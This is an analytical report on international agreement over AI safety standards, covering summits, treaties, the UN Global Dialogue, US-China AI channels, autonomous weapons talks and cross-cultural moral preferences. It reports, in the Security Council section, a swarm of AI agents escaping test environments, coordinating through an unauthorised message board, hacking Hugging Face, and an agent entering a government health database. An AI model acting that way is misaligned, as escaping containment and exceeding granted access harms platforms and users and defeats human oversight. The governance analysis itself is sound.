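# Whether countries can agree on AI safety standards, and how to govern when they do not

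## What it would mean for countries to agree on AI safety

International agreement on AI safety is agreement among governments about how companies should build, test and release AI systems that could do serious harm. Britain hosted the first global summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The main concern is frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The basic case for common rules is that a company can release such a model in dozens of countries at once, so a country that regulates only its own developers leaves its people exposed to models from elsewhere. Whether governments can agree on common rules, and whether rival camps within each country can, depends on what counts as agreement, because governments can sign the same statement and still disagree about nearly everything it would require companies to do.

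### Standards, principles, laws and treaties

In AI safety, "standard" can mean two things. A safety standard sets how much risk an AI system may pose, or what its maker must do to limit that risk. For example, it might require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they release it. An implementation standard specifies how to carry out and check such requirements, including the test, the threshold, the paperwork, and the inspector.

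Lawmakers can word either kind loosely or tightly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that tie developers to one named test protocol. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper advises governments to begin mostly with principles and become more specific over time, partly because regulators still have limited expertise and the risks are changing quickly. This is sensible advice for one country, but in an agreement between countries, principles leave signatories the most room to differ.

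Agreements also differ in legal force. A law binds people and companies in one country, and a treaty binds the states that join it. A technical standard is a document from an expert body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, that may describe a product or a way of working. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes laws and regulations as "hard law", and technical standards, codes of conduct and principles as "soft law". *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) points out that nominally voluntary standards gain force when treaties, national mandates or government purchasing rules incorporate them.

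### Six levels of agreement

Countries can agree at some or all of six levels. The table illustrates each level using the requirement to test, before a model is released, whether it can help with biological weapons.

| Level | What two governments share | The biological-weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A sentence | Both declare that developers should run such a test |
| Aims | The purpose of the sentence | Both want to stop people without expert training from making a pathogen with a model's help |
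| Facts | An estimate of the risk | Both believe that current models do, or do not, give such people real help |
| Rules | A binding duty with the same scope | Both oblige the same developers to test the same models |
| Tests | A procedure and a failing score | Both use the same tasks and the same cut-off |
| Enforcement | Power to act, and a way to check | Officials in both can stop a release, and each government can see whether the other does |

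Governments do not have to reach these levels in order. Laboratories in two countries can use the same test even if their governments have no common rule, and two governments can agree on a rule for different reasons.

Biological weapons are close to the easiest case for agreement on aims. Even here countries' aims differ somewhat, because the AI abilities that could help someone make a weapon also help medical researchers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which is an attempt at agreement on facts, discusses this problem. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to advise on it. The report recommends no policy.

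The evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, but making a weapon also takes equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. "Uplift studies" measure the risk more directly by comparing how well people do a task with a model and how well they do it with, for instance, only the internet. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, generally without statistical significance, but their samples were small and the models they used were soon outdated. A more recent study found that AI helped substantially on tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Two governments could read all of this carefully and still estimate the risk differently.

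Suppose both countries nevertheless write the requirement into law. Each must then define which models its law covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early set of proposals for governing these models, favours a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which keeps the law close to its purpose. But the paper acknowledges that somebody would then have to assess how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the law applies to it. Some of its authors would rather cover any effort to develop novel and broad capabilities. A law about general-purpose models may also miss specialised biological design tools. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, with 61.5% of those fully open source. Another study they cite found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

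Whether a model passes could depend on which test a country uses. The same model might fail a troubleshooting exam in one country and pass an uplift study in another. Uplift studies that measure help with actual weapons may also breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and some withhold the results. Foreign governments then have to trust the outcome without being able to check it.

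Countries would also have to agree on what counts as a failing score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have their own thresholds for biological risk, and in 2025 each put extra safeguards on a model because of them. OpenAI described its step as precautionary, given a lack of "definitive evidence". Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but could not rule it out. Governments would face the same choice about the burden of proof, because a model with such uncertain results would pass under a law that requires proof of danger but fail under one that requires proof of safety.

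Countries also differ in who may stop a model's release, and in the United States it is, for now, the developer. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

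The American benchmark measures hacking ability but not biological capabilities, so two governments that both "test for dangerous capabilities" may be testing for different dangers. A White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), and the framework was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Mingyan Liu objects that the same official both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check (Federation of American Scientists, 2026, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*). Secrecy may be reasonable for a test of hacking skills, but it leaves other governments without a published text to copy if they want to match the American threshold.

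Even close allies can disagree over who tests AI models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House reversed the request within about three weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times.

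### Forms of agreement

Uniform agreement means that all the countries that matter have the same requirements, tests and enforcement. For frontier models, those are at least the countries whose companies build them. Governments have four less demanding options, which are easiest to tell apart in a hypothetical case in which Canada requires an uplift study before release and Japan requires only a written troubleshooting exam.

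Harmonisation means changing national rules so that they become alike. Canada and Japan might both amend their laws so that each required the exam and the study. If every country that matters did this for every part of the rules, they would reach uniform agreement, but harmonisation can stop well short of that. A minimum standard is a requirement that all parties accept and that each may exceed. Under such a standard, both countries would require the exam, and Canada would also keep requiring the study.

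Under mutual recognition, both countries keep their own laws, but each accepts the other's approval or test result as meeting its own rules. In this example, Canada gives up more than Japan because it would admit models that never went through an uplift study.

Regulatory interoperability means that different countries' rules overlap enough for one set of evidence to serve several of them. If Canada and Japan defined covered models in the same way, and Canada used the Japanese exam as the first stage of its study, a developer could run the exam once and send the results to both regulators. Canada would still require more evidence, and the two regulators could still reach opposite verdicts.

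Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and they treat harmonisation as effectively the same concept because both simplify the regulatory landscape. That may be close enough for a company's compliance department, but the difference matters a good deal when governments disagree. A government that cannot get a stricter law through its parliament, and does not trust foreign inspectors, may still be able to accept a common reporting format.

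### Why breadth and depth pull apart

The breadth of an agreement is how many countries join it. Its depth, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define it in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, is how far it requires them to depart from what they would have done without it. A country that already tests its models and then signs a promise to test them has agreed to something shallow, and its perfect compliance proves very little about cooperation. Downs and colleagues compare this with judging school orchestras by their mistakes, which an orchestra can keep down by choosing easier music.

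Reluctant members are one source of the trade-off. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, sets out the usual argument before criticising it. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote by majority on a single level of cuts for all members. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the first five join, the third state's preference wins, and the treaty is deeper. The same applies to a vote on how strict a biological test should be. In real negotiations, a reluctant state can also refuse to sign, which may give it more influence than a vote would. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators limited its legal obligations so that the United States could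 join without a Senate vote, but American membership proved temporary.

Deeper agreements are harder to enforce. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and promise each other equal cuts. The deeper the promised cut, the more each country can gain by cheating. A 5% cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements generally need stronger punishments. They also need verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, and a classified AI test is much harder to observe than a tariff.

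Gilligan's conclusion is more hopeful, because he shows that the trade-off follows from assuming that all members must adopt an identical policy. When states in his model bargain over separate policy levels, the trade-off disappears, and excluding reluctant states does not make the agreement deeper. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did not require the same level from each member. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Uniform agreements are therefore the most exposed to the trade-off, and looser ones may escape part of it.

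It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Pollution adds up, so even a modest cut by a reluctant state helps. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and remove many of the safeguards. One release from the least strict country could undo much of what testing achieved elsewhere. Separate terms also take more work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier observe in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement offers every state the same deal whatever its compliance costs, while tailored two-country deals multiply transaction costs. Thirty countries would need 435 such deals to cover every pair.

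### Three claims and what would count against them

The claims to test are that uniform agreement is unlikely both between and within countries, and that governance can still work without it. Signatures on an agreement are weak evidence for or against any of these claims. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regimes, estimates the depth of cooperation from what member states do, because this may differ greatly from what they agreed on paper. AI agreements should also be judged by what countries do.

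The claim that countries will not agree on AI safety standards would be wrong if the governments that host the leading developers adopted the same tests and failing scores, allowed verification, and enforced the results against a company that wanted to release its model anyway. Steady progress toward this would weaken the claim well before every step was complete. The lack of uniform agreement so far is only weak evidence for the claim, since governments have been holding summits on the subject for only three years. Cihon and colleagues note that one round of world trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months.

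Evidence of agreement within a country would be a safety rule that rival parties vote for, that survives a change of government, and that states or provinces match in their own laws. Preemption, in which a national law overrides state or provincial laws on the same matter, would not be enough, because it can produce a single rule while the disagreement continues.

"Governance can work" is hard to test without a definition. Here it means that differing national rules, taken together, keep the risk from frontier models well below what it would be with no rules. Widespread regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move an activity to the place with the weakest rules, would count against the claim. So would a serious incident with a model that failed one country's test and reached the public through another. Evidence that governments will not agree is not evidence that they can manage without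 agreeing, because uniform agreement could be both unlikely and necessary.

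## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, governments had signed many statements about AI safety but had agreed on very little that would oblige a company to test a model or let an official stop its release. The last column of the table gives the highest of the six levels that each main agreement reaches on safety: words, aims, facts, rules, tests or enforcement. These ratings are judgements, and some are generous.

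| Forum | Parties | Date | Binding? | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | November 2023 | No | Aims |
| Seoul summit (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | May 2024 | No | Aims, with a plan for thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to members and others; the US, UK and EU signed on the first day | Opened September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Rules, in general terms |
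| Paris summit | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US and UK | February 2025 | No | Words |
| India summit | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | February 2026 | No | Words |
| G7 summit, Évian | The G7 countries | June 2026 | No | Aims, on children's safety |
| Pax Silica summit (AI statement) | The US and 34 other countries | June 2026 | No | Words, mainly about growth |
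| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 163 country delegations | July 2026 | No | Words |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | July 2026 | Agreement to found a body | Words |
| UN Security Council briefing | 15 council members | September 2026 | No | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The US and China | September 2026 | No | Aims |
| US-China understanding on military AI | The US and China | November 2026 | No | Aims, on the American account |
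| Autonomous weapons talks, Geneva | States in a UN arms conference | November 2026 | Undecided | None yet; a decision to draft rules |

### Four summits and a treaty

At Bletchley Park, the United States, China and 26 other countries joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no duties for developers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further by naming help with chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk and planning to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to set and publish their own risk thresholds and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

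The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with only voluntary commitments.

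Over these four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the agreements' safety content shrank. This is consistent with the trade-off between breadth and depth, but reluctant states were only part of the cause. The hosts also shifted the focus from safety at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, and many of the newer participants cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

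The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, and it enters into force only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. The United States signed it under President Joe Biden, but later presidents do not have to seek ratification.

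Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would do little about frontier models. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each party may choose whether to apply these duties directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Most research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt. Because of these gaps, the convention would largely not require anyone to test whether an unreleased model could help with biological weapons. The convention does set rules, but they are closer to principles, and two countries could both comply while treating the same developer very differently.

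### Smaller groups with other priorities

Smaller groups should find deep agreement easier, but so far they have mostly used their meetings for other things. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how France brought the heads of AI companies to lunch with G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. The leaders' clearest commitments on AI were about children. They called for products that are safe by design and suited to the user's age, and for coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The G7 already had a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report how they manage risk. G7 officials updated the scheme in May, but the leaders left it out of their texts.

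The United States and China have each gathered a group of countries. Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. Neither group is mainly about safety, but a government could later use either one to propose a safety test to friendly countries. The two groups could also end up with separate tests.

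### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give every member state a seat. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Six months of consultations had already exposed a difference in priorities. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reported in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions to develop and govern AI. A country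 without these can hardly run its own safety tests, so the two priorities do not necessarily conflict. Still, governments that rank capacity-building first are unlikely to spend the forum's two days discussing failing scores.

The co-chairs, who are the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. They recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's digital office lists in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

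- AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging social, economic and ethical implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout an AI system's life.
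- Governing AI is beyond any one government, company or institution, and the UN, because every country belongs to it, is a good place to look for convergence and to make existing initiatives more coherent.

No government seems likely to object to much of this, which is probably why the co-chairs could record it. None of the four points specifies what a developer should test. They are also the co-chairs' observations, so they do not commit the 163 delegations the way a signed declaration would.

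The United States had a small role in the UN Global Dialogue, taking part at working level, although Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as outside the Dialogue or peripheral to it. Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, gave remarks on adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative, by contrast, warned of a race to the bottom.

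Aneja and Gupta mainly object that the UN has no legal authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments. They also point out that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussion. They want future sessions to separate the harms that researchers have already documented from those that still need debate, and to base mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines on the documented harms. That would be sensible, but the red lines would need the agreement of the same governments that kept the first session general.

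*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) takes a more patient view. It argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on more than the lowest common denominator, and that the first session's job was to get the process running. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. That session may be the last, as the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

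### The Security Council hears the AI companies

By September the risks looked less hypothetical. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France, which held the Security Council presidency, called a ministerial briefing for 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) identifies it as the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Also on 23 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

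Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, all spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports requests from them that were much more specific than anything in the Geneva summary. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states check what frontier models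 can do.

Most of these requests concern tests and verification, where governments had agreed on least. The companies have a commercial interest in them as well as a safety one, because a single international standard would cost them less than dozens of national ones, and a demanding standard might be harder for smaller rivals to meet. But industries rarely ask the Security Council to supervise them, and BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman also told the council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

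The United States has rejected global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same session, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so the council cannot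 impose such a framework over its objection.

China is more open to the UN but has also left much of its position unstated. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Yet at the council its ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against forming cliques and promoted open-source models. A country can support oversight in general and still reject any particular inspection, and no one at the UN has yet asked China to accept or reject a specific one.

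Britain plans to try again through the G20, a group of major economies. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the council that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. Before that, the United States will chair the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain can set the agenda as president but cannot outvote the United States.

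### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have made more progress with each other than either has made at the UN. This began in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the agreement in general terms on 19 May.

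The September summit in Washington added some detail. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) matches on both points. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

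The accounts differ on the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's report of the same deal used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference may be only stylistic, and the White House evidently means AI in general. But "super intelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses humans, and under that definition a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could exclude nearly everything that has gone wrong so far.

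Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Like the red telephone, the channel might be useful even without common rules. Two governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still both want to know whether an attack on their computers was deliberate or came from an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. A quick and credible answer might prevent retaliation.

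Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

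The most concrete outcome became public a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's wording varied during the interview, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that no one should launch major military operations without a human being involved. The narrowest version would let a drone choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation, while the widest might forbid an automatic defence against incoming missiles. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would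 cover far more decisions, but the evidence for it is Bessent's description.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue was meant to be the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times supposed, or a separate meeting of officials, as the Associated Press's phrase "AI-specific dialogue" suggests. The difference matters because presidents can agree to set up an incident channel, but specialists would have to decide what goes through it.

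### Autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They had been discussing these weapons for 13 years. Experts now have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

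The decision on autonomous weapons is the only recent one that gives governments the job of drafting rules. This is real progress, but there are reasons to expect less for frontier models. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject, and diplomats had over a decade to learn each other's positions. Governments are also the main buyers and users of weapons, so they can change much of what happens by giving orders to their own armed forces. To control frontier models, they would have to regulate private companies, some of which are far ahead of them technically.

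The American rules may be changing. In June, Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues. The existing directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which already allows considerable freedom over where in the process a human exercises that judgment.

### What no text defines

The biggest gap in the US-China channel is the meaning of "incident", which, as Stan points out, the White House did not define in its fact sheet. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That threshold would exclude minor failures, but each government would presumably decide for itself which incidents qualify.

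The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the missing definition matters. The agents came from an American company and hacked a platform that developers use all over the world. If the channel had existed, it would have been unclear whether the United States had to warn China as soon as the agents escaped, only if they reached a Chinese computer, or not at all, because it could treat the attack as a crime between companies. China would face the same question about a Chinese model. A government that reports early reveals something about its companies' most advanced systems, and possibly about weaknesses in its own defences, so each government has a reason to wait unless they agree on what triggers a warning and set a deadline for it.

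Human involvement in military decisions has the same problem. A person might approve each target, approve a whole operation in advance, or watch a system work with the power to stop it. All three could count as involvement, but they give very different amounts of control, especially if the person has only seconds to respond. The two governments also haven't announced any way to check which of these the other's forces use. Satellite photographs helped to verify limits on missiles, but they would be of little use for this because software can change without visibly altering a weapon.

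Agreements on civilian AI have the opposite weakness, because they contain many terms that governments could define but have chosen not to. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the four themes at Geneva, and delegations could support it without accepting a maximum risk, a set of tasks or a failing score. The Seoul ministers planned to work on thresholds, but more than two years later, no summit has adopted any.

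### The full levels and the empty ones

Governments agree most widely that AI is worth discussing. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, whereas only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier. Governments also agree on many aims. Hardly any government wants AI to help terrorists make a pathogen, harm children or start a war by accident, and the narrow bans that Amodei proposed would build on this agreement. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* give governments a common body of evidence, although no government has to accept it.

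Rules are much scarcer. Besides the Council of Europe convention, there is the EU's AI Act, which gives 27 countries the same binding law on frontier models. The Act is the strongest evidence that countries can agree, but its members already shared a parliament, a court and a single market, and they do not include the United States or China.

Cooperation on tests has gone further than the table suggests, because much of it happens below the level of ministers. Government AI safety institutes from several countries formed a network in November 2024 and have run joint testing exercises. In Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation methods and resources with organisations abroad. Such work can help laboratories measure the same thing in the same way, but it does not determine what happens to a model that does badly. Outside the EU, no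 international body has the power to stop a frontier model's release.

The United States and China appear together in several rows of the table, but none of those agreements creates a binding duty. This matters more than the number of missing signatures because the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. An agreement between the two would therefore cover about nine-tenths of that capacity, a larger share than the Montreal Protocol's first members had of the chemicals it limited. Even a strict agreement among all other countries would cover only about a tenth.

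## Disagreement about values and about risk

Two governments can disagree about a safety rule because they have different values. One might be more willing than the other to give up economic growth for safety or liberty for public order, or might care more about sharing AI equally. They can also disagree about the facts, such as how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen and how many people the pathogen would kill. Evidence can in principle settle the factual dispute, but governments with different values may still disagree about the rule no matter how much evidence they have.

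Most real disputes mix disagreement about values with disagreement about risk. Suppose a government will require developers to get a licence to release a frontier model only if licensing prevents more expected harm than it causes. Let p be the probability of a disaster that licensing would prevent, H the harm the disaster would do, and C the harm licensing would do. The government will require licences when p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H. The probability p is a question of fact, although nobody knows the answer exactly. The ratio C/H depends partly on values, because estimating it requires weighing lost growth and liberty against lost lives.

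Say government A considers the disaster 100 times as bad as the cost of licensing, so it wants licensing if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. Government B cares more about growth and considers the disaster only 20 times as bad, so its threshold is 5%. If A puts the probability at 2% and B puts it at 0.5%, they will disagree about licensing, and neither will easily be able to tell how much of the disagreement comes from values.

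### After an accident that everyone observes

Suppose an AI agent running part of an electricity network cuts off hospitals in a dozen countries, killing hundreds of people, and investigators publish complete records of what it did. If both governments then put the probability of another disaster at 3%, they agree on the facts, but A still wants licensing and B still does not, because their values differ. If the accident instead convinces both that the probability is 10%, both want licensing, even though neither has changed its values. In this example, different values block agreement only when the shared estimate falls between the two governments' thresholds.

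The accident would narrow disputes about whether an agent can do this outside a laboratory, how much damage it can cause and which safeguard failed. It would do much less to settle whether officials should be able to block a release, whether companies should read users' conversations to catch misuse, or whether a poor country should slow its adoption of AI because of risks created elsewhere. Some factual disputes would also survive, because one accident shows that something can happen but is little evidence of how often it will. Supporters of licensing would cite the accident as proof that licensing is needed, while opponents could blame the electricity company for it.

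The July attack on Hugging Face was a mild version of this accident. The United States and China then agreed on their incident channel, but American opposition to global governance remained, which is roughly what the thought experiment predicts. This is only weak evidence, though, because nobody died in the attack and the two governments had planned a dialogue before it.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of how moral preferences about machines differ between countries, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), is about self-driving cars. It used an online game in which a car cannot avoid killing someone and the player chooses who dies. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The game varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries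 and territories made almost 40 million choices.

The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over the other features. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones.

Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and used an algorithm to group those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

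- A Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players from countries with strong legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally, and players from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The closer a country was culturally to the United States, the more its players chose like Americans (a correlation of 0.49).

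The clusters can make countries sound more opposed than they are. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses scores that run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest, out of 117 countries. On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0, but Japanese players still preferred on balance to spare more lives, though less strongly than players in any other country. Every country leans the same way on each of the three dilemmas the paper examines (number, age and status). If values about AI safety follow the same pattern, most governments will care about both growth and lives but weigh them differently. They could then agree on aims quite easily and still struggle to agree on what counts as a failing score.

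The main objection is that the game forced people to discriminate. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some American and British participants the option of treating both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. Large majorities also wanted cars to ignore fitness and status.

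In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered that the wording had made equality attractive, because it was the only one of the three options that did not mention killing. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although most people still chose it for nearly all the personal features. Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 players who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equality in the middle. Most of the strong preferences remained, including the one for the young, but the preference for high-status people disappeared.

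Both sides have a point, and their dispute shows how much measured values can depend on the question asked. Paulo, Bigman and their co-authors argue that even "equal" is ambiguous. A car could treat people equally by ignoring their ages, by choosing at random, or by giving each life the same weight and so saving the larger group.

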